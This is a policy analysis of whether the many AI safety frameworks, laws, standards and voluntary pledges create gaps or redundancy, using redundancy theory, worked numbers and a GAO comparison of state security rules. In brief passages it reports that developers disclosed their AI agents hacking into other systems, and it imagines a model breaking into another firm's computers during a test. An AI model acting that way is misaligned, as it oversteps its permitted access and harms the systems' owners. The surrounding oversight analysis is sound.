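# Does the growing number of AI safety frameworks create gaps or redundancy in practice?

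## The frameworks, and what counts as overlap, duplication or a gap

AI safety frameworks set out how a company should manage the risks of the AI it builds or uses. They include laws, technical standards, voluntary commitments, and policies that companies write for themselves. Governments, standards bodies and companies have published hundreds of them over the past decade, and one company can now fall under half a dozen at once. Each new framework might cover a risk that earlier ones left out, but it might also make the company repeat work or produce a document that doesn't change how it handles its models.

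Suppose a company develops a large general-purpose model and sells access to it in California and the European Union. California law requires it to publish a safety policy and report serious incidents to a state office. EU law requires it to assess much the same risks and report serious incidents to EU authorities. The company is also certified against an international standard for AI management, so auditors inspect its management system every year. Its chief executive has signed voluntary commitments at the White House, under which other auditors are to examine its models. If one of those models breaks into another firm's computers during a test, the company may have to report the incident to both California and the EU, and its auditors will probably want an explanation. None of that paperwork would settle whether any framework required a measure that would have stopped the model, or whether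 the company had put one in place.

### What the company has to follow

The oldest general framework this company deals with is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. It is voluntary and contains no technical instructions. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (understand the system and where people will use it), measure (test and monitor it) and manage (put resources where the risks are). NIST is now revising it. According to a notice above the text of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), one reason is that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The overview page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* also lists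 a supplementary "profile" for generative AI, from July 2024, and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, from April 2026.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, describes how an organization should run its AI work: who leads it, how staff assess risks, and how managers review results and correct mistakes. The AI Journal's *Global AI Governance* notes that ISO designed the standard for certification, whereas the AI RMF is guidance and comes with no certificate. Adrian Saxton, a consultant who helps organizations choose among these documents, reports in *A blueprint has to choose* (2026) that the British accreditation body UKAS approved its first certifier for the standard only in January 2026, and that the AI RMF was still under revision in October.

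The EU AI Act is a law that has been in force since August 2024, though its duties take effect in stages. Most of them depend on what people use an AI system for, and the Act has no rules for uses of minimal risk. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly harm on a large scale, and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. A company that signs the code can point to it as evidence that it complies with the Act.

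A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on when its most capable models become dangerous and what it will then do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024. A typical policy sets a threshold, such as a model that gives a novice real help toward building a biological weapon, and names the safeguards the company will have in place before a model reaches it. These policies began as voluntary, though lawmakers have since built on them.

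California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the laws that did so. It requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish such a policy and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, and a violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

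The newest text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" here means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day, which is why "SI" appears in the titles of recent government documents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that sets out four layers of checks on each company, among them evaluators from outside and independent oversight at board level. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the companies agreed to work with independent auditors on whether their systems do what the designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems. OpenAI and Anthropic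 had already disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other systems. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) more usefully describes it as voluntary.

There is at least one more framework, a voluntary one for testing frontier models that the White House finalized in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had not released it, so nobody outside the process can tell what it adds to the others.

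### How many there are, and why

The largest count in common use covers only standards. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, analyzed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a catalog run by Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, tracks laws separately. There are fewer than 517 distinct standards, because the Hub lists successive versions of some standards as separate entries. For example, one standard from the engineers' association IEEE appears three times. Some entries are also early drafts.

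Most of the 517 will never apply to the company in the example. They include a British standard for validating AI in healthcare and another on the operational safety of automated vehicles, which a developer that sells neither has no reason to consult. Schiff also cites a 2010 count of more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop to show how complicated governance can get. But those standards mostly cover different things, such as the wireless signal or the plug, and the laptop works because they do. A large number of standards can therefore involve very little overlap, so the total alone doesn't show whether there are gaps or redundancy.

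Another measure is the number of types of governance document. *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft that the nonprofit Partnership on AI wrote with Microsoft, arranges these types in a "stack" by level of abstraction, with multilateral declarations at the top, legislation in the middle and detailed industry standards at the bottom. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stack had eight layers in 2020 and 15 in 2025. Each layer is a type of instrument, so the increase means that new types came into use, not that the number of rules nearly doubled. The counts also depend on how the drafters divided the layers. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) uses only five: laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and metrics, and certification. The direction of the change is therefore probably more reliable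 than the exact counts.

Schiff's first explanation for the number of frameworks is delegation. Legislators have little time and even less expertise, and AI moves quickly, so they settle on broad principles and leave the details to standards bodies. Legislators delegate in other fields too. Schiff cites an analysis of major US laws from 1947 to 2016, in which more than 99% gave agencies meaningful responsibility. With AI, though, several bodies often work out the details of the same principle at once, with little coordination.

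Governments and standards bodies also compete to lead. A government that writes rules first can hope that others will copy them, and a standards body gains influence over the field if its benchmark becomes the usual one. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, written for an Indian think tank (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), likewise connects rivalry between countries with rules that have become "more complicated and divided". This competition would tend to produce overlap, since every contender wants to cover the central topics.

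Companies also want to forestall heavier regulation with rules they can live with. Schiff describes industry bodies racing to write frameworks that look robust and stay friendly to business. The Accord looks like an example. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But according to Basu, the Accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so it may end up as one more layer under a later law. Schiff draws these explanations from earlier literature and does not measure how much each contributed.

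Officials and specialists who discussed the "Decoding AI Governance" draft in April 2026 broadly agreed that the number of instruments was not in itself the problem. They saw some fragmentation as a natural result of working toward shared norms. Tanner and colleagues, who summarized the discussion without naming speakers, also report a worry that reconciling overlapping duties is hardest for small organizations and public bodies. Schiff is more pessimistic but accepts that variety can help when sectors differ.

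### Requirements, controls, audits and certificates

Here, a framework is any organized set of expectations for managing AI or security risk, whether or not it is legally binding. A requirement is one thing an organization must do to follow a framework. A control is a measure the organization takes to meet a requirement or reduce a risk.

The difference between the last two matters more than it may seem. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the files that hold what a model has learned) from theft. The control might be a rule that two named employees must approve any copy. The same control could also help satisfy the EU code and the security clauses in a customer's contract. The company would then need one control, and perhaps three descriptions of it, for three requirements. A company can also meet some requirements with a document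 and no control.

Schiff separates frameworks that prescribe a process from those that prescribe an outcome. A process-based standard requires a company to carry out certain steps, such as an impact assessment, while an outcome-based one requires it to reach a target, such as a maximum error rate. An auditor can verify steps fairly easily, but they may become box-ticking, where a company meets the wording of a requirement, or produces the evidence for it, without reducing the risk. Targets are tied more closely to results, but they are harder to audit and companies can game them. The AI RMF is process-based, and ISO/IEC 42001 largely is too, so much of the repetition that companies might face is in steps and records.

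An audit examines whether an organization does what a framework requires. The organization's own staff or outsiders can carry it out. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that the organization meets a standard. Accreditation is the check on the certifiers, which UKAS carries out in Britain.

The AI Journal points out that a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, not its AI systems, so two developers could hold the same certificate and release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Auditors under the Accord are supposed to assess the systems themselves. The company in the example will therefore have two sets of auditors doing largely different work, and it would be a mistake to cancel one contract as redundant. Schiff also suspects that companies, and even auditors, have reason to prefer lower and simpler standards. That would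 make a certificate less valuable, and comparing the standards' texts would not reveal the problem.

### Telling overlap from duplication

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has studied a similar problem in government for years. Its 2015 guide, *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication*, defines the three terms in its title. Fragmentation means that more than one agency works in the same broad area of need. Overlap means that agencies or programs have similar goals, do similar things or serve similar people. Duplication is narrower and means that they do the same thing for the same people. GAO notes that some fragmentation and overlap may be appropriate, because a problem can be too complex for one agency.

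This report adapts GAO's definitions by replacing agencies with frameworks and the people served with risks. Two frameworks overlap when they address the same risk or activity, though not necessarily in the same way. They create duplication when they make an organization do or report the same thing twice with no added protection. That last condition makes the definition stricter than GAO's, because some repetition is useful. A second inspector may find a crack in a boiler that the first missed, whereas a second program's payment for the same worker's training course is waste.

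Incident reports show how hard it is to tell overlap from duplication. Suppose a company loses control of a model and somebody dies as a result. The company must report to California's emergency office within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. Under the EU code, it must also report to the Commission's AI Office within ten days. One team will write both reports from the same facts, so they certainly overlap and appear to be duplicates. But the Commission can restrict the model's sale in Europe, which California's emergency office cannot do. Whether the second report adds protection depends on whether the Commission would have learned of the death anyway, and on what it does with the report. The report is duplication if nobody at the Commission reads it, but not if reading it leads to a fix, so the texts of the two rules can't settle the question.

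Useful redundancy is overlap in which a second check catches failures that the first one misses. This requires the checks to differ in ways that affect what they catch. If a developer's own team tests whether a model will help with biological weapons, and outside evaluators then repeat the team's questions, the evaluators will tend to pass whatever the team passed. Evaluators who write their own questions might find failures the team missed. A chart showing which frameworks include which requirements would look the same in both cases.

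Companies create some duplication themselves. Saxton warns against keeping a separate register of AI risks beside the corporate risk register, because the board then has "two lists and no single view of its risk". No framework in the example requires a second list, but a company that sets up a new team and spreadsheet for each new framework will end up with one.

### Gaps on paper and gaps in practice

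A gap can exist on paper, meaning that no framework that applies to a company addresses a risk. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that gives dangerous medical advice to one user at a time falls well short of that, but consumer protection or product liability law might cover the harm. A careful reader can find a gap on paper, but only by checking all the applicable frameworks, because an omission from one of them may reflect a sensible division of labor.

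The other sort of gap is a risk that frameworks address but nobody controls. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says that almost all countries and organizations endorse some set of AI principles, and cites the complaint that these stay aspirational until somebody turns them into tools and tests. Incident response is a more specific example, for which organizations have long had guidelines from computer security. In May 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents, including gaps in preparedness and response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists remaining tasks that include updating the agency's own guidelines for security incidents and dividing responsibilities more clearly between those who develop a model, those who deploy it and those who use it. A developer and its customer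 may each have a written incident plan but expect the other to act first, and checking the two plans against a list of required topics would not reveal the problem.

More frameworks can close the first kind of gap without affecting the second. They might even widen the second if staff who could be testing safeguards spend their time preparing evidence for several audits. Establishing this would require evidence from inside companies about how staff use their time, because the rules themselves don't show it.

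### Why look at security and finance

Such evidence hardly exists for AI yet. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the Accord is about two months old. Computer security and financial control have much longer records. For two decades, a listed American retailer that takes card payments has had to comply with both the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which governs controls over financial reporting, and the card industry's security standard, and to work out which controls serve both. Researchers have also had time to count failures, such as data breaches in computer security and published accounts that companies had to correct in financial control.

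The comparison is also justified because supervisors are already bringing AI into the same systems for managing risk. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), an October notice about technology risk in large organizations, lists AI with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains as risks that executives should weigh together. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) has 16 components, and several extend work that banks have done for years, including checks on their statistical models, oversight of suppliers, cybersecurity and internal audit, so the same people in a bank will often be responsible for AI and for its other risks.

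The parallel is weaker in two respects. The first is that AI risks are less well measured. An accountant who finds an error can usually put a sum on it, but NIST warned in 2023 that the complexity of AI systems makes failures difficult to detect, and that changes in the data behind a system can alter its behavior in ways that are hard to understand. Basic methods are still being prepared, even for "uplift", one of the central quantities in frontier safety, which is how much a model adds to what a person could have done without it. NIST released a draft on how to evaluate uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment only on November 24. Evaluators who disagree about uplift may be disagreeing about what to measure, whereas security auditors who disagree about a firewall can check its settings.

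AI also changes faster than the rules for it. Standards bodies work by consensus, which is slow, and Schiff counts the resulting lag among the field's main problems. NIST's catalog of security controls for federal agencies has included a limit on failed login attempts since 2005, and that advice is still good. By contrast, the AI RMF needed a supplement for generative AI 18 months after its release. A mapping between two AI frameworks, or a study of whether one of them works, can go out of date while it is still being checked.

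How much this matters depends on the control. Evidence that tighter access rules prevent theft from company networks should apply fairly well to the theft of model weights, because the thieves and the networks are much the same. That evidence is little help in judging whether a test for dangerous capabilities detects them.

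## What theory predicts when rules and overseers multiply

Some idea of what effects to expect from extra rules and overseers makes the records of computer security and finance easier to interpret. Theorists have debated these effects for decades, mostly for government agencies, aircraft and nuclear plants, and several of their arguments are simple enough to work through in numbers. Most of the numbers are illustrations, not estimates, so how they change as checks accumulate matters more than their exact values. A check here is anything that can catch a failure before it does harm, such as a company's own test or a regulator's review.

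### Why overlap can help

*The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces the conventional approach to accountability to Herman Finer, who argued in 1941 that democratic government depends on clear lines of command and control. On that view, two agencies should not have the same job. The political scientist Martin Landau disagreed in a 1969 essay, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022). He drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a system with enough spare parts can be more reliable than any of its parts. Von Neumann was trying to work out how to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. According to Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009), his solution was to give the same information to several identical machines and accept the result that most of them produced.

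The probabilities of independent failures multiply. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor, who wrote a book on redundancy in government, on the example of a car with two brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, and a fault in one doesn't affect the other, both fail together one time in 100. With a third such circuit, all three fail together one time in 1,000.

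Suppose that a developer, an outside evaluator and a regulator each test a model before its release, and that each misses 20% of dangerous models. Two checks together let through 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and three let through 0.8%. Three such checks would therefore do better than a single check that misses only 2%. The third check probably costs about as much as the second, yet it catches four-fifths of what the first two let through, which is why Landau thought the price of redundancy could be manageable.

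Multiple checks provide redundancy only if they can catch the same failures. If one framework covers biological weapons and another covers the theft of model weights, the second closes a gap but adds no redundancy, because the company still has only one chance to catch each problem. Its safety then depends on every framework working, much as a production line depends on every step. In Acquisition Talk's example, a line with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time works only 36.6% of the time.

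Landau also thought that overlap helps people notice mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. The blog's own example is the Pentagon, which was paying one supplier an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch. According to the blog, nobody could have known that a launch was possible for under $100 million until SpaceX built a competing rocket. A second evaluator might expose a weak safety test in the same way, but only if somebody compares the two sets of results.

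### When checks fail together

On June 24, 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean. A 747 can fly relatively safely on one engine, and engineers had considered the loss of four so unlikely that the industry taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. Downer explains that the engineers' calculation had left out the possibility that a single cloud of volcanic ash could clog every engine at once. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the cloud.

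Engineers call it common-cause failure when several checks fail together because they depend on the same thing. Suppose each check in the earlier example still misses 20% of dangerous models, but a quarter of those misses (5% of all dangerous models) are shared by every check. The remaining 15% are independent. The usual engineering approximation adds the two parts, so three checks together miss 0.05 + 0.15³, or about 5.3%. That is more than six times the 0.8% they would miss if all their misses were independent. Adding more checks would hardly help, because the total can't fall below 5%.

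Making the checks less alike would help more than adding another. If the portion of each check's misses that all the checks share fell from a quarter to an eighth, three checks together would miss about 3% instead of 5.3%. Adding a fourth check like the existing ones would only lower the figure to just over 5%.

Systems with identical designs can fail together. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost in 1996 after its guidance computer and the backup, which ran the same software, met a number too large for them and shut down within milliseconds of each other. Systems with different designs can also fail together. In a DC-10 accident in 1989, an engine exploded and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems, even though the manufacturer had given them separate pumps and differently designed power sources. With AI, the common element might be a test that every evaluator uses, or the developer's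 own description of its model. Several regimes may also rely on the same few evaluators.

A backup can also fail long before anyone needs it. Downer mentions a reserve part in the Boeing 737's rudder control that did so little work that it could break without anyone noticing. Similarly, if an incident office has never had to handle a serious AI incident, its existence is little evidence that its staff would know what to do.

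Nobody knows what share of their failures AI checks have in common. Engineers can try to measure this share by testing two components together and counting joint failures, but this requires many failures, and catastrophic ones are rare. For AI, it would probably be more practical to plant known faults in a model and record which faults each evaluator finds.

### The cost of false alarms

*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both letting a bad project through and stopping a good one, errors that an agency launching spacecraft can make. In a later book, Heimann compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, whose political superiors tell it not to delay useful drugs but have little tolerance for accidents.

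Suppose that each of the three checks, besides missing 20% of dangerous projects, wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones, and that all these errors are independent. If any single objection stops a project, a sound project goes ahead only when all three checks approve it, which happens 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The other 27% of sound projects stop. Different rules for combining the checks give very different results:

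| What stops a project | Dangerous projects missed | Sound projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| An objection from the only check | 20% | 10% |
| An objection from any one of three | 0.8% | 27% |
| Objections from at least two of three | 10% | 3% |
| Objections from all three | 49% | 0.1% |

Three overseers who must all agree before anyone acts are worse at stopping danger than one overseer alone. In this case, the number of overseers matters less than who can block a decision.

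Whether 27% is too high depends on the stakes. If two of 100 projects are dangerous, going from one check to three, each with a veto, stops about 17 more sound projects and catches on average 0.38 more dangerous ones, or roughly 44 more sound projects stopped for each additional dangerous one caught. That tradeoff would be clearly unjustified for a chatbot that recommends restaurants but clearly justified for a model that could help start a pandemic.

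If the checks are alike, the calculation also overstates how many sound projects are blocked. Three overseers who use the same overcautious test will object to the same sound projects, so the total stays near 10%. But they will also tend to miss the same dangerous ones. Most AI frameworks give nobody a veto, so by themselves they should stop few projects of either kind.

### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

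All of this assumes that adding a check doesn't weaken the existing ones, which may be false if the same people have to work on all of them.

Suppose a safety team has the equivalent of four full-time staff (B = 4), and each framework takes up half of one person's time with evidence, forms and meetings (c = 0.5). With n frameworks, the team has B − nc people left to find and fix problems. Assume the share of failures it misses is exp(−k(B − nc)), where k measures how productive the remaining work is. With k = 0.5, each extra person catches about 39% of what the others missed. Under one framework, the team has 3.5 people left and misses 17% of failures. Under three, it has 2.5 and misses 29%. Under eight, it has nobody left to find and fix problems, so it misses every failure.

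The result follows from assumptions that are easy to dispute:

- The budget is fixed. A new law may instead persuade a company to hire, and if it adds more than half a person for each framework, the team ends up with more time than before.
- The paperwork protects nobody. In practice, somebody who has to write down how a company guards its model weights may discover that it doesn't.
- The frameworks don't improve the work. If two additional frameworks directed staff to risks they had neglected, and so raised k from 0.5 to 0.7, the team would again miss 17%.
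- Every framework costs as much as the last. A company with a common control set (one internal list of controls, linked to every framework that each control helps to satisfy) can reuse its evidence, so the second and third frameworks may cost much less.

Combining this with Landau's argument gives a break-even point. In the example, each added framework increases the share of failures the team misses by 28%. An outside check that comes with the framework therefore has to catch at least 22% of what the team misses to offset the framework's paperwork. If reusing evidence reduced that paperwork to a tenth of one person's time, 5% would be enough. A good independent evaluation should meet either threshold, but an auditor who reads the company's documents and never tests the model might not catch even 5%. Surveys would have to measure how much time companies really spend.

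### How people respond to other checks

People, unlike brake circuits, can know that others are backing them up. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, examined proposals to put more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan argued that adding guards was tempting partly because officials have to be seen to act after a disaster, even when its causes are unclear. New frameworks could appeal for the same reason after an AI incident.

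Sagan gave three ways in which extra protection can backfire. One is that a new component can make all the components fail together. In his hypothetical example, 40% of engine failures on an aircraft disable all the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. When individual failures are rare, adding a second engine lowers the risk of losing all power to about a fifth below that of a single engine. Adding a third raises the risk to about a fifth above that of a single engine, because any of the three might start a fire. A developer that gives several outside evaluators access to its model weights faces a similar trade-off, since each evaluator can find flaws but is also another place from which the weights might be stolen.

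People may also slacken when they expect others to do the work. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sets out Sagan's model of this effect. In this model, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, three are slightly less effective, and six are completely ineffective.

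Bunn pointed out that the result depends heavily on how much each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness. If each new guard instead multiplies it by 0.85, the total climbs to about 92% with five guards and never collapses. If the multiplier is 0.95, the total rises to nearly 100% and stays there as many more guards are added. Guards who feel outnumbered may also run, so more colleagues could make each of them braver. Bunn knew of no public data on how strong any of these effects were, and suggested measuring them in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already held. I think Bunn's argument is stronger, at least on the numbers, because Sagan showed that adding guards can backfire but not that it usually does.

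Slackening can also be rational. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies to give a task, while the agencies choose their own effort. Each may leave the work to the others, and several agencies can then achieve less than one. A simpler game, the volunteer's dilemma, shows why. Suppose every overseer wants somebody to examine an AI model, and the effort of examining it is a quarter as large as the benefit each overseer gets from having it examined. A lone overseer always examines it. If two overseers can't see what the other is doing, and both follow the same strategy, each skips the work 25% of the time, and nobody examines the model in about 6% of cases. With three, each skips it half the time, and nobody examines the model in 12.5% of cases. The problem disappears if each overseer is held accountable for doing its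 own examination, or if one of them is assigned the job.

Sagan's remaining worry is that backups make people overconfident. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals in the joint that failed in 1986, and managers who had favored a delay changed their minds when an official reminded them of the backup, but the cold had stiffened both seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the disaster differently, blaming a culture in which NASA had gradually come to accept deviations as normal. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* also gives overconfidence a smaller role. In that model, common failures made extra guards counterproductive, and slackening by guards wasted effort. Overconfidence did not backfire on its own, but it left the system more exposed to a common failure. The model assumes that more guards are harder to supervise, so it shows how Sagan's mechanisms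 could interact, not how often they do.

Several overseers can also leave a responsibility unassigned. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen has used the term "underlapping" jurisdiction for cases where no agency clearly has authority. A dozen AI frameworks could overlap heavily on testing before release and still leave it unclear who should shut down a customer's copy of a model. In *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, Gersen (2014) also discusses the shared powers in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform, under headings such as "Either-Or Enforcement" and "Mother-May-I". The difference between acting alone and having to ask first matters for the same reason as in the table above.

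### Compliance without much effect

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and keep them only loosely connected to daily work. Outside demands can conflict with the work and with one another, so an organization that took them all literally might get nothing done, and satisfying each on paper is easier. If they were right, box-ticking should increase as frameworks multiply, even at companies whose managers are sincere.

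Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that because auditors need something they can inspect, organizations arrange their work to leave records, and auditors come to examine the system of control more than the work itself. An AI company under several audits would then put more effort into things that leave a good record, such as signed approvals and training logs, and less into things that don't, such as pursuing a researcher's hunch that a model is behaving oddly.

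These arguments are less precise than the calculations, and it is hard to say what would refute them. A formal structure can also begin to influence what a company does over time. A company may publish a safety policy mainly for appearances, but SB 53 then penalizes it for departing from the policy, and employees can cite the text when they object to a release. Whether a company follows its policy probably depends on whether anyone checks what it does.

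### Many regimes or one

A reply to much of this is that nobody yet knows which AI rules work, so settling on one set would be foolish. Landau argued for trying several strategies at once and keeping them separate, because every plan is an experiment and needs something to compare it with. Political scientists make a similar case for "polycentric" governance, in which many bodies try different policies and learn from the results.

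The effects of separate AI rules are hard to tell apart. If one developer follows California's law, the EU code and an international standard at the same time, nobody can tell which of them prevented an accident. Comparison is easier when different companies follow different rules, but the largest developers sell almost everywhere and may well use one set of procedures for all their markets. To learn from each other's rules, regulators also need to publish failures in a form that others can compare.

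Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, argue that a central international body could avoid duplicated work and contradictory rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, governments encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, although these are potent greenhouse gases, and took decades to resolve the conflict. Central bodies also make participation cheaper for poorer countries and civil society groups, because they have fewer meetings to attend.

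On the other hand, central bodies are slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, which is a very long time in AI. A central body is also a single target for lobbyists, and if it fails, everything that depends on it fails too. Cihon and colleagues note that a decentralized system would fail this way only if all its institutions broke down at once. This is Landau's argument again, and it has the same weakness, because the institutions may all depend on a few powerful governments and the few companies with the computing power and expertise.

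Separate regimes also let companies and governments choose the forum that suits them. Overlap can limit this. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that after the financial crisis Congress should have considered more overlap between bank regulators, because a bank that can choose its exclusive regulator can pick the weakest. A developer that has to satisfy both California and the EU can't avoid the stricter rules by choosing the other regime.

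Coordination is an option between one regime and many. Freeman and Rossi (2012) find that tools such as formal agreements between agencies and joint policymaking can reduce costs while preserving the benefits of shared authority. In the calculations above, coordination lowers the overhead c. But it can also raise the share of failures that the checks have in common, if regulators who used to run different tests agree on one. Merging forms and deadlines therefore seems safer than merging tests and judgments.

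Cihon and colleagues did not conclude whether centralized or fragmented governance is better. They expected fragmentation to persist, which it has, and proposed monitoring whether the various bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without a central authority.

### Predictions to test

The theories disagree, but they do lead to predictions that evidence could contradict:

1. Extra checks catch more failures when they use different methods and information. Evaluators who share tests, or who rely on the developer's account, should miss the same things. Records showing that such evaluators regularly catch each other's misses would count against this.
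2. Each added framework takes time from safety work unless the company hires more staff or reuses its evidence. Complaints about paperwork would support only half of this prediction. The other half requires evidence that controls got worse.
3. Certificates and written policies spread faster than failures decline. Specific controls that somebody tests in operation should have a clearer connection with fewer failures than certificates do. If certified organizations fail much less often than similar uncertified ones, the argument about empty compliance is in trouble.
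4. Frameworks repeat the popular topics and leave gaps where one organization's responsibility ends and another's begins. Serious incidents should then often involve a duty that was already on paper, or that two parties each left to the other. If most incidents instead involve risks that no framework mentions, companies need broader rules more than better coordination.

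## Comparing the texts of security rules

Comparing frameworks side by side should show whether new ones mostly repeat the controls in older texts or fill gaps by adding controls those texts lack. Security rules are easier to compare than most because many of them draw on the same source, NIST's catalog of security controls, so a reader can match their requirements control by control.

### Four rulebooks for the same states

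US state governments hold a lot of federal data. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shares tax information with them, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) shares criminal records, the Social Security Administration (SSA) shares personal details, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) shares health insurance data. Each agency sets its own security rules for the data and assesses whether states follow them. Nearly every state has to satisfy all four sets of rules.

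GAO's *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States* (2020) compares the four rulebooks. The auditors started with the 1,682 controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a control) then in the NIST catalog and picked the 616 that leave a value for the organization to set, such as how many failed logins lock an account. They then looked for requirements that only one agency had, values that differed from at least one other agency's, and requirements that covered only part of NIST's guidance.

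| | CMS | FBI | IRS | SSA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements in the sample | 281 | 118 | 220 | 61 | 680 |
| Only this agency had it | 54 (19%) | 24 (20%) | 5 (2%) | 3 (5%) | 86 |
| Conflicting parameters | 139 (49%) | 72 (61%) | 131 (60%) | 48 (79%) | 390 |
| Incomplete use of NIST guidance | 26 (9%) | 63 (53%) | 22 (10%) | 30 (49%) | 141 |

These percentages are probably higher than the share of conflicts across the whole catalog, because GAO chose controls for which agencies have to set a value, which is where values can differ. The 390 is a count of requirements, so when two agencies set different values for one control, GAO counts both. If each requirement corresponds to one control, the agencies disagreed on between 139 and 195 controls.

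The 86 unique requirements are the table's best evidence that extra rulebooks add something. Only CMS told states to scan their networks at least weekly for unauthorized hardware and software, and only the IRS required automated alerts about suspicious activity. GAO doesn't report how much each rulebook adds to the others, but limits can be calculated from its totals. CMS had the longest rulebook in the sample, with 281 requirements, and the other three had 399 between them. At least 227 of those 399, more than half, dealt with controls that CMS already required. The rest added between 32 and 102 controls that CMS lacked.

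The rulebooks protect different data, so this kind of overlap isn't always duplication. A weekly scan of the network that holds insurance records does not protect criminal records on another network. The overlap is duplication only where a state keeps both kinds of records on the same systems and has to demonstrate the same control twice.

Overlap can also make up for a vague rule. SSA told states to assess their security controls but didn't say how often, whereas the IRS wanted an assessment every year. A state would probably assess the controls on SSA's data annually too if it kept both agencies' data in one data center, but it might not if it kept the data separately.

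The agencies had reasons for their differences. SSA had exchanged data with states since the late 1970s, long before the NIST catalog existed, and kept wording that states already knew. The IRS has to follow tax law. An FBI advisory board changed NIST's wording during reviews. But officials at all three agencies acknowledged they hadn't coordinated their current requirements with other agencies. CMS had consulted other agencies in 2015, but the other three had all revised their rules since then. GAO accepted that some differences might be justified, but only the FBI and the IRS had documented why they needed their unique requirements.

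### Values that differ and values that contradict

"Conflicting" is a strong word for some of these differences. The four agencies told states to keep audit logs, the records of who did what on a system, for the following periods:

| Agency | Minimum retention |
|---|---|
| CMS | 10 years |
| IRS | 7 years |
| SSA | 3 years, preferably 7 |
| FBI | 1 year |

If each period is a minimum, the rules require a state to keep its logs for at least ten, seven, three and one years, and a state that keeps everything for ten years satisfies all of them. Requirements like these are nested, meaning that anyone who meets the strictest one also meets the others. But the state then pays to store FBI-related logs for ten times as long as the FBI requires. It could avoid this by separating the logs, but separate systems also cost money.

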